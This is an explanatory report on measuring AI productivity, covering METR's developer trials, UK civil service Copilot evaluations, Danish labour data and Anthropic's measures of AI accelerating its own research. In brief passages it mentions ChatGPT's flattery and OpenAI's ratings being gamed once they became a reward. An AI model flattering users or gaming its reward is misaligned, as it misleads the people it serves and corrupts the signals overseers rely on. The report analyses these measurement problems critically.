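A holdout group works only if the bot does not affect the customers in it, but in a support centre both groups may wait for the same human agents. If the bot solves many problems, the queue gets shorter for the holdout group too, and the trial understates the benefit. If the bot passes on many confused and angry customers, the holdout group waits longer, and the bot looks better than it is. The company can reduce this *spillover* by giving each group its own agents. It could also switch the bot on and off for everyone in randomly chosen weeks, although it would need many weeks and could not measure the bot's effect on renewals.

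Results can also go out of date when a vendor replaces the underlying model, the hotel software gets new features, or customers start asking different questions. The share of problems the bot solves may even fall because the company has improved its help pages and customers no longer need to ask the easy questions. A small permanent holdout group helps to separate such changes from a decline in the bot, because the new questions reach both groups. After a major update, the company should read a new random sample of conversations without waiting for the quarterly figures.

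Random checks are poor at finding rare harms. If reviewers read n random conversations and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. After 300 clean conversations, that is 1%. At Commonwealth Bank's two million conversations a month, 1% would be 20,000 serious errors a month. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, reviewers would have to read 30,000 conversations without finding a serious error. A company that worries about rare harms should also search for them by testing the bot with difficult cases before launch, looking through transcripts for words such as "lawyer" or "double-booked", and giving customers an easy way to report mistakes.

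If repeat contacts prove to be a good measure, managers may write them into the vendor's contract or tie developers' bonuses to them. The vendor can then lower the number either by improving the bot or by hiding the contact button for two weeks, so the number is no longer an independent check. The same happened to OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings once they became a reward.

The hotel company can protect itself by tracking at least one measure that it never uses as a target. For example, it could phone 400 randomly chosen hotels each quarter and ask whether their last problem has been solved. If repeat contacts keep falling while more of these hotels report unsolved problems, somebody has probably found a way to reduce repeat contacts without helping the hotels.

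## Developers who misjudged how much AI sped them up

Companies often judge whether an AI tool helps their staff by asking for *self-reports*, which are users' own estimates of how the tool affected their speed, quality or output. Self-reports are quick to collect, and staff know their work better than outsiders do. But to say how much time a tool saved, staff have to guess how long the same task would have taken without it.

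In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared programmers' estimates of how much AI had sped them up with measured times. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had become slower. The AI models they used are long out of date, so the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The misjudgement still matters because companies still rely on this kind of estimate.

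### A coin flip for every task

Becker and colleagues work at METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

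Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted. Those numbers can rise because AI writes longer code or because people split their work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this by fixing each task before the coin flip and measuring how long it took:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They reported how long they spent on each one, including any corrections after another programmer's review, and usually recorded their screens. These times are also self-reported, but developers didn't have to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI.

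Before adjustment, tasks took 34% longer on average with AI. But the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues estimated that AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
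| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

On these figures, a task that needed 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and the developers believed it had taken 80.

The trial is better evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect than that AI slowed them down. The interval comes close to zero, so the true slowdown could have been trivial. But even if AI had added only 2% to the time, the developers would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

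### Why the tools slowed them down

With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and doing the work by hand.

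The setting also favoured the developers over the AI. AI helped less on the kinds of task a developer already knew well, and these developers knew their projects very well. The projects were large and old, and much of what a programmer needed to know about them was not written down. One developer explained that the model lacked the information that a particular line of code had to be kept for the sake of older data.

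Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the AI's unreliable output, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, unwritten knowledge about the projects, and the developers' optimism about AI. Optimism is on the list because using AI was optional, so a developer who noticed that it was wasting time could have stopped. The evidence for each explanation is only suggestive, since 246 tasks are too few to compare many subgroups reliably.

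### Why they did not notice

The developers were fairly good at judging how long tasks would take relative to one another. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. Judging the effect of AI is harder because a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it. The average developer completed about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and the tasks ranged from minutes to hours. A developer couldn't reliably detect a 19% difference from so few tasks that varied so much in length.

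That explains why the developers missed the slowdown, but not why they thought they had been faster. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and people may remember easy work as quick work. The developers had also expected to save 24% of their time, and with little clear evidence to go on, they may have kept believing something close to that.

### What critics made of the trial

Willison, the programmer who collected examples of ChatGPT's flattery, suspected that the trial mainly showed how long it takes to learn to use AI well. He pointed out that 56% of the developers had never used Cursor before. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did work faster with AI.

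Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, replied that earlier studies had found speed-ups among people with similar or less experience with their tools. Over 90% of the developers had used language models before, and the expert forecasters knew how experienced the developers were. Rush accepted that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours, which the trial could not test. He added that developers who rely on AI for long enough may get worse at working without it, which would increase the measured benefit of AI even if the tools stayed the same.

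The developers' inexperience with Cursor could plausibly explain the slowdown, although Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. One experienced user's result is little evidence either way. Even if inexperience did cause the slowdown, the developers didn't notice that they were working more slowly.

Developers may have done more within each task when they used AI, which would make their estimates more excusable. With AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. But those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, when they should have been slowed down more if extra work explained the slowdown.

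The trial covers one unusual kind of work, and Becker and colleagues warn against assuming the slowdown applies to new projects or unfamiliar code. The size of the perception gap may also differ in other settings. METR's researchers know of no other study that has compared a survey with a field experiment for the same people and the same measure, so a manager can't correct a self-report by subtracting 39 points.

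### The follow-up, and a confusing minus sign

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools. It included more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and explained why they did not trust them.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
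| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) described the result for returning developers as a "speedup of -18%". The minus sign means that tasks took less time, but the phrase is easy to misread as a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review published in August, seems to have misread it this way. It reports that the follow-up left the estimate for the original group "essentially unchanged", although the estimate moved from 19% more time to 18% less.

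Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up, and the trial also ran into problems. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

### When people refuse to work without AI

The second trial needed developers who would do about half their tasks without AI, and more refused than in the first trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some. One participant compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. The people who declined probably included many who expected the most from AI.

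The developers who took part could choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% told METR they had left some out because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

An invented example shows how this lowers the estimate. An engineer at the hotel-software company has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three.

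| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven ordinary tasks | 14 | 12.6 | 10% |
| Three that suit AI | 6 | 1.8 | 70% |
| All ten | 20 | 14.4 | 28% |

Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that people submit. If the engineer withholds the three tasks that suit AI, researchers will find a saving of 10% instead of 28%, even if they randomise the other seven perfectly.

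Suppose a better model saves 70% on a fourth task. The true saving rises to 34%, but the engineer keeps that task out of the trial too, and the researchers again find 10%. Such a trial can therefore miss real progress, and the problem grows as the tools improve.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the longest of these, the tasks they did finish would make working without AI look faster than it is.

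Timekeeping had also become unreliable, because developers now started an agent on one task and worked on another while it ran. Suppose a developer spends five minutes giving instructions, the agent works for 40 minutes, and the developer spends ten minutes checking the result. The task took 55 minutes if the agent's running time counts and 15 if it doesn't. If it would have taken 45 minutes by hand, AI either added 22% to the time or saved two-thirds of it.

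METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low, but notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error. The blogger TFD tried to estimate the size of that error in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026). TFD combined both groups of developers and found a 6% speed-up overall, with 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% for the rest. TFD then assumed that half the data was missing and that the missing cases resembled the most favourable ones, which raised the estimate to about 20%.

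That figure is a deliberately generous guess, since nobody has data on the missing tasks. The difference between 12% and 5% suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much. This evidence is also weak, because TFD tried several cut-offs and chose one that made the difference large.

### What 349 technical workers said

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. When METR instead asked how much AI changed the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

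Gains in speed and value can differ because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the other nine-tenths, the whole week's work would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks without it, so the academic can truthfully claim to be 3.9 times as fast. But without AI, the academic would not have built the website and would have spent that tenth of the week on something else. If the website is worth one and a half times as much as that other work, and every hour of the usual work is worth the same, the week's value rises by only 5%.

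Employers care mainly about value, but METR suspects that people tend to think about speed when asked about productivity, including in Anthropic's surveys of its own staff. Speed is easier to judge than value, which depends on what colleagues and managers find useful. However, a figure for speed can miss the benefit when AI makes a worthwhile project possible.

METR asked about value in three ways. Respondents estimated how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, it would take to replace them, and what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months should say they would have produced about half the value in one. The answers were moderately correlated but less consistent than they should have been. METR removed ten of the original 359 responses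 because they had too many contradictions or other signs of carelessness.

These checks can catch careless answers but not sincere mistakes. The developers in the first trial were also consistent, since they expected to save 24% of their time and later believed they had saved 20%.

METR looked closely at the seven survey respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Two more claims did not fit what METR knew of the tools' abilities. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. It had too little information to judge the other two. METR therefore confirmed none of the seven claims, but people who give such extreme answers may be worse judges of their gains than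 the typical respondent.

METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have become more realistic after learning about the first trial, they may have overcorrected, or their work may benefit less from AI. METR weakly favours the first explanation, which would mean that people can learn to make better estimates.

The sample is another weakness, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had unusually strong opinions about AI. The survey is more useful for comparisons, such as between speed and value, than for estimating the average gain across the profession. Comparisons over time are doubtful, though, when they rely on memory. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI. The respondents and the trial's developers were different people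 doing different work, so the survey answer may be right, but nobody measured the respondents' gain at the time.

METR recommends asking about value in future surveys, and suggests prioritising managers or productivity researchers over the people who do the work. Managers see what a team delivers, so their estimates may be better grounded, but they may also have chosen the tool and want it to succeed. METR has not tested whether managers judge more accurately.

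### Trials from later in 2026

Researchers can stop participants from keeping tasks back by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this approach. Researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and asked them to make a program for training AI models run faster. Each participant had eight hours of active work, not counting time spent waiting for an agent. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

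Everyone had AI, so nobody had a reason to refuse. But the result compares two models, so a company can't use it to judge how much either one helps compared with working by hand. It also comes from a single task with a clear numerical target, the kind of work where AI tends to do well.

A company can also measure the work its teams finish. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so checking code took up some of the time saved in writing it. Because firms chose when to adopt the tools, this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it suggests why a developer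 could correctly report writing code much faster while the company gained less.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial with social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. Anthropic randomly gave 400 of them access to Claude Code, its coding agent, with two free months, and followed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more projects that involved data, but they did not submit or post more papers.

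Researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents produced more than those who had not. A university that compared only these two groups might have attributed the whole difference to the agents, although productive researchers may adopt new tools sooner.

The trial does not show that coding agents are useless for research. Six months is short for a social science paper, and some of the additional projects may lead to papers later. In the control group, 35% of people also used AI for data analysis, compared with 42% of those given Claude Code, so the trial measured the effect of somewhat more AI use. A comparison with researchers who used no AI might have found a larger effect.

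## Two evaluations of the same office assistant in the UK civil service

In late 2024 about 20,000 UK civil servants in 12 organisations tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service, which ran the three-month trial, reported that Copilot saved participants an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade, which had 1,000 of the licences, carried out its own evaluation and found no robust evidence that Copilot had made its staff more productive.

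Both findings can be true, because people can save time without producing more. But both evaluations relied mainly on staff to estimate how much time they saved, and the developers in METR's study believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

### How one survey question produced 26 minutes

The calculation appears in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users answered a survey in which they estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, choosing from bands that ranged from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts replaced each band with its midpoint, counted the top band as 60 minutes and took the average. About 17% of users had noticed no clear saving, while more than a third reported saving over half an hour.

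The 60-minute cap lowers the average, since a person who saved two hours counts as saving one. Other features of the survey probably raise it. The survey had no control group, so respondents had to imagine a whole day's work without Copilot. They also seem to have been unusually keen users. Only 2% had never used Copilot during the trial, whereas usage logs show that about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days.

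The government nevertheless applied the average to everyone. Workplace Journal's *Government AI trial cuts nearly two weeks of admin time per year* (2025) repeated the claim that the savings were equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back every year. That figure matches a total of 260,000 days (20,000 people saving 13 days each) divided by 230 working days in a year. But if the 7,115 respondents saved 26 minutes a day and the other 12,885 licence holders saved ten, the average would be about 16 minutes and the total would be almost 40% lower.

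In a written statement published by UK Parliament (2025), a minister described the experiment's methodology as "robust". The Government Digital Service was more cautious in its report, advising readers to consider the self-reported time savings alongside other research on the value of such figures. It also said it could not identify how people spent the time they saved.

### A diary entry for every task

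The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) describes a more detailed method. The department asked its licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November 2024. For each task they did with Copilot, they recorded how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. They also noted whether they had used Copilot's output, and whether they would have done the task that week without a licence. The department received 300 usable diaries, which covered 1,424 tasks.

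It used the last two answers to adjust the savings. Let T be the hours a task took with Copilot and M the estimated hours without it. Then:

Time saved = M − T, if the person used the output and would have done the task anyway

Time saved = −T, otherwise

Suppose an official spends half an hour using Copilot to make a chart that would take two hours by hand. If the official needed and used the chart, Copilot saved an hour and a half. If the official discarded it, or made it only because Copilot was available, the department counted the half hour as lost.

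The table gives the average hours saved per task for some of the uses.

| Task | Unadjusted | Adjusted for unused outputs | Also adjusted for extra tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Making slides | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Creating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
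| Arranging meetings | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The saving on drafting hardly changes, presumably because civil servants have to write most of those documents anyway. The saving on images disappears mainly because people didn't use many of the images. Most of the drop in the saving on data analysis comes from analyses that staff would not otherwise have done that week.

The department did not publish a daily total, but its figures can be used to make a rough estimate. Multiplying the average time saved on each kind of task by the number of times that task appears in the diaries, adding the results, and dividing by 300 people and five days gives nearly an hour per person per day before the adjustment and about 25 minutes after it. The adjusted figure is close to the Government Digital Service's 26 minutes.

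This confirmation is weaker than it looks because only about a third of licence holders responded in each case, and both results depend on guesses about how long work would have taken without Copilot. The survey also didn't ask people to subtract wasted or extra work. If they didn't subtract it on their own, the 26 minutes is more comparable to the department's unadjusted figure, which is about twice as high.

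### Why the adjustment may be too harsh

The adjustment treats every extra task as worthless. But an official who chooses to spend half an hour on a chart presumably expects it to be worth at least half an hour of work. It is probably worth less than two hours, or the official would have made it by hand. If so, the net benefit is between zero and an hour and a half. The unadjusted figure assumes the top of this range, while the department's adjusted figure of minus half an hour is below it. The adjusted figure would be right for a chart made out of curiosity that turned out to be useless, which probably happened fairly often in a trial of a new tool.

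The diary asked whether people would have done the task that week, which made the adjustment even harsher. If Copilot let someone finish an analysis a week early, that analysis could count as a pure loss.

Unused outputs can also distort the estimate of time lost. Suppose someone spends ten minutes on a draft with Copilot, discards it and writes the document by hand in 50 minutes. The diary asked how long the task took, so this person might reasonably enter one hour. The department would then count an hour as lost, although the person lost only ten minutes by using Copilot.

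In other ways the adjusted figures may overstate the time saved, because the adjustment doesn't correct wrong guesses about how long a task would have taken without the assistant. If people guess three hours for a document that would have taken two, the reported saving is an hour too high, and the diary would not show the error.

### What researchers saw when they watched

To check the diaries, the department's researchers watched 11 people do short, invented tasks over a shared screen. Some of the 11 had Copilot, and the rest were colleagues in similar jobs without it. Some tasks involved analysing a dataset in Excel and presenting the results on a PowerPoint slide, and others involved summarising two reports and writing an email about them. The researchers timed the tasks from recordings, and someone who did not know who had used Copilot scored the work from 1 to 5.

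| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excel analysis | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summary of reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

The results for summaries and emails broadly agree with the diaries, but the Excel result does not. Diary-keepers reported saving time on data analysis even after the adjustment, while people in the observed sessions were slower and less accurate with Copilot. With slides, Copilot users were almost eight minutes faster, but their work was much less accurate. An official who didn't notice the mistakes would record a saving in the diary, even if a colleague later spent more than eight minutes correcting the slides.

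The department concluded that the observed sessions showed similar trends to the diaries, and so bias had little effect on the reported savings. The sessions cannot support this conclusion, because two of the four tasks conflicted with the diaries and the groups were tiny. Three people did each task with Copilot. Without it, three people did the Excel and PowerPoint tasks, and two did the summary and email. The average time for summarising the reports without Copilot would be the same if one person had taken 25 minutes and the other 58. The saving on summaries is large enough to be fairly believable, but the gap of four and a half minutes in Excel could easily be due to differences in skill.

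A few dozen participants would have made the test much more informative, particularly if each had done two similar tasks, one with Copilot and one without, in random order. Comparing each person's two results would then largely cancel out differences in skill.

### Whether people used Copilot enough to save 26 minutes

The department's usage logs recorded an average of 72 Copilot actions per user over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. If these users saved 26 minutes a day, as in the cross-government trial, each action would have had to save about 23 minutes.

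That is possible for some tasks. The diary-keepers thought Copilot saved them about 42 minutes each time it transcribed or summarised a meeting. But they thought it saved only 12 minutes on an email, and in the observed sessions it saved 13 seconds.

People who answered the cross-government survey probably used Copilot more than the average licence holder, since 39% of them said they used it several times a day. Someone who used it four times a day would need to save only six and a half minutes each time to save 26 minutes a day. The logs therefore give less reason to doubt the respondents' own estimates than to doubt the figure of 1,130 working years, which is based on the assumption that all 20,000 licence holders saved as much time as the respondents.

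### What the department did not find

The department wrote that its trial did not find robust evidence of improved productivity, and that it had collected limited data on productivity because measuring it was not a key aim. The headline of Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) described the result as "time savings but no productivity improvement". Productivity was one of the evaluation's three themes, but the questions under that theme were about time saved and extra work.

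The department asked six colleagues without licences whether they had noticed any improvement in people who had Copilot, and none had. This is very weak evidence, because a colleague would probably not notice if someone finished a briefing half an hour early.

The department could have learned more from how it handed out licences. It gave about 70% to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff, so it had most of what it needed for a randomised trial. It could have compared the roughly 300 randomly chosen people with similar colleagues who were not selected, for example on how quickly each group answered correspondence. But it did not collect such data, and only 18% of the diaries came from the randomly chosen group. Thomas and Woolgar (2025) wrote in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* that the department was still assessing whether Copilot was good value for money.

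The models behind office assistants have improved a great deal since 2024, so neither evaluation is a good guide to how much time Copilot saves now.

### A later trial with a comparison group

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also took part in the cross-government trial, and continued its own until March 2025. The department's report, *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compares survey answers from 1,716 staff who had Copilot with those from 2,535 who did not. The analysts estimated that Copilot saved its users 19 minutes a day "across 8 routine tasks", such as writing emails and searching for information.

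This figure is an average across the eight tasks, not a total, so it isn't comparable with the 26 minutes. The estimates for each task range from nine minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information, and they add up to 155 minutes, or more than two and a half hours a day. But when asked directly in the survey how much time they saved, only 30% of users said more than an hour. The two sets of answers are hard to reconcile, which suggests that people are not very good at reporting how they divide their day.

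The estimate also depends heavily on whether the analysts adjust for interest in AI. It was 10 minutes with no adjustment, 11 or 12 after adjusting for grade, age, job and similar characteristics, and 19 after also adjusting for interest in AI. The analysts attribute the rise to enthusiasts tending to spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide part of Copilot's effect. This may be right, but the survey measured interest after people had been using Copilot for months. If Copilot itself made its users more interested in AI, adjusting for interest could distort the estimate.

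The department did not assign licences randomly, and staff reported all the outcomes themselves. Its evaluation still improves on the earlier two because non-users described their own working days, so nobody had to imagine a day without Copilot.

### Where the saved time goes

The Department for Work and Pensions also asked users what they did with the time they saved, and 89% said they spent it on other work. At the Department for Business and Trade, some people told interviewers they had more time for strategic thinking, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

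Small time savings are hard for an organisation to use. Seventeen people must each save 26 minutes to free up one working day of about seven and a half hours. If they work in 17 different teams, no manager can assign that day to other work, and each person has a slightly less hurried afternoon. Work also has to wait for other people, so finishing a briefing on Tuesday instead of Wednesday makes no difference if the minister reads it on Thursday.

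An organisation may still find such a tool worth paying for. Neurodiverse staff at the Department for Business and Trade were significantly more likely than others to recommend Copilot, and one user with ADHD said it had "levelled the playing field". Measures of time saved or output would not fully capture this benefit.

### Danish workers' pay and hours

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares the savings Danish workers reported from using chatbots with official records. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 people in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to government data on pay and hours. They then compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

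Two years after the launch, the study found no difference in the changes and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. It also detected no gain in pay among people who used chatbots every day or who reported saving more than an hour a day.

Chatbot users earned more than comparable non-users, by about 9% where employers encouraged chatbots and 4% where they did not, but this gap already existed before ChatGPT.

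The reported savings could be real despite the Danish results. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), estimated that users saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about 12 minutes a day, and that only 3% to 7% of productivity gains reached workers' pay. If both estimates are right, pay would have risen by at most 0.2%, far too little for the study to detect. Recorded hours would not fall either if people filled the saved time with other work. The researchers could not check whether firms produced more, because their data on firms' finances stopped in 2022.

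Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may overestimate how much chatbots help them, or may accept easier work in place of higher pay. They doubt that exaggeration is the full explanation, since workers say that chatbots have not changed their earnings. But people who report their pay accurately, because they see it every month, can still misjudge how long a task would have taken by hand.

The survey also found that chatbots create work. About 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with 8% elsewhere. Roughly a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking the chatbots' output or dealing with ethics and compliance.

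Some of this work falls on people who don't use chatbots. One in ten teachers who had never used one reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. A survey that asks only users how much time they save would miss this extra work.

### What executives report

Executives see a whole firm's results, so they might notice a gain that individual workers cannot judge. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, published the paper. According to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's labour productivity over the past three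 years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The first version of the paper, in February, put the share reporting no effect at over 80%.

About 31% of the firms did not use AI, so their executives had little reason to report an effect. If none of them reported one, then still only about 16% of the firms that used AI saw some change in productivity.

The executives' answers are self-reports too, and the executives had to guess how productive their firms would have been without AI. Their answers imply an average productivity gain of 0.29% over three years. In most firms, ordinary changes in sales or staffing would hide an effect of that size, so an executive who reports no effect may have been unable to see one. General scepticism about AI is a less likely explanation for such answers, because the same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

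## An AI company measuring its own acceleration

Anthropic has more reason than most firms to measure how much AI speeds up its staff's work, because it uses its Claude models to help build the next ones. If each model speeds up work on its successor, new abilities could arrive before the company knows how to make them safe. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI".

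Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in its models' overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

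Anthropic needs to know how fast its models are improving. Measuring this takes months because each new model adds only one point to the trend. Surveys and code counts are available sooner, but they describe how staff work, so the company has to infer the pace of progress from them.

### Faster staff and more code

Anthropic published several internal figures in *When AI builds itself*, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports the details. In March 2026 the company surveyed 130 employees, whose median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview multiplied their output by four. Anthropic thinks the real number is a bit lower, and cites METR's finding that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

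The answer is also hard to interpret, because the 349 technical workers in METR's survey reported much larger gains in speed than in value.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's average contributor merged eight times as much code per day as before coding agents arrived. This count doesn't depend on anyone's guess, but lines of code are only a proxy for useful software, and AI may write more lines to do the same job. Anthropic calls the increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain."

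Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems, up from low single digits before February 2025. Counting scripts and experimental code, the company's leaders put the share above 90%. Claude's share of the code is a proxy for how far Anthropic has automated coding, and it becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. If people write one unit of code a day and Claude writes nine, Claude's share is 90%. If Claude then doubles its output to 18, its share rises only to about 95%.

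A high share of code written by Claude doesn't imply a speed-up either, because an engineer could spend as long instructing Claude and checking its work as writing the code would have taken. At Anthropic, human review has already become the bottleneck. The share would also make a poor target, because engineers could raise it by asking Claude for code that nobody needs, much as staff at the Chinese medical-device company padded their AI use to meet a quota.

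How much work the AI saved in some of the most impressive examples depends on what would have happened without it. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Claude saved Anthropic those four years only if the company would otherwise have paid someone to do it.

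### Measuring Claude's part in research

Progress in AI also depends on choosing good experiments. To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had made a poor choice about what to do next. Mythos Preview suggested a better step in 64% of them, compared with 51% for a model from six months earlier. This is useful evidence that the models improved, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than people, because the person had chosen badly in every case. To compare them, Anthropic would have to include moments when the person chose well and count how often Claude would have done worse.

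Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research is done by AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then graded the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

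By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. Using a separate grader is sensible, but two Claude models may make the same mistakes. To check for this, people could grade a random sample without seeing Claude's grades.

The steep rise may also depend on the scale's cutoffs. Suppose Claude did 55% of the work on most tasks in February and 65% in August, and the grader counts anything above 60% as leading. Claude would go from leading almost no tasks to leading most of them, although it was doing only slightly more of the work.

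### A survey with no answer for "very unlikely"

Employees' answers can also make AI look less capable than it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, separate from the March survey of 130. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

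METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found the survey weak evidence for this conclusion. The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so people who thought the chance was 40% had to choose the same answer as people who thought it was 0.1%, a very large difference when the risk is a catastrophe. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" and surveying more people.

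The wording may also have led staff to give lower answers. They read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. One table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

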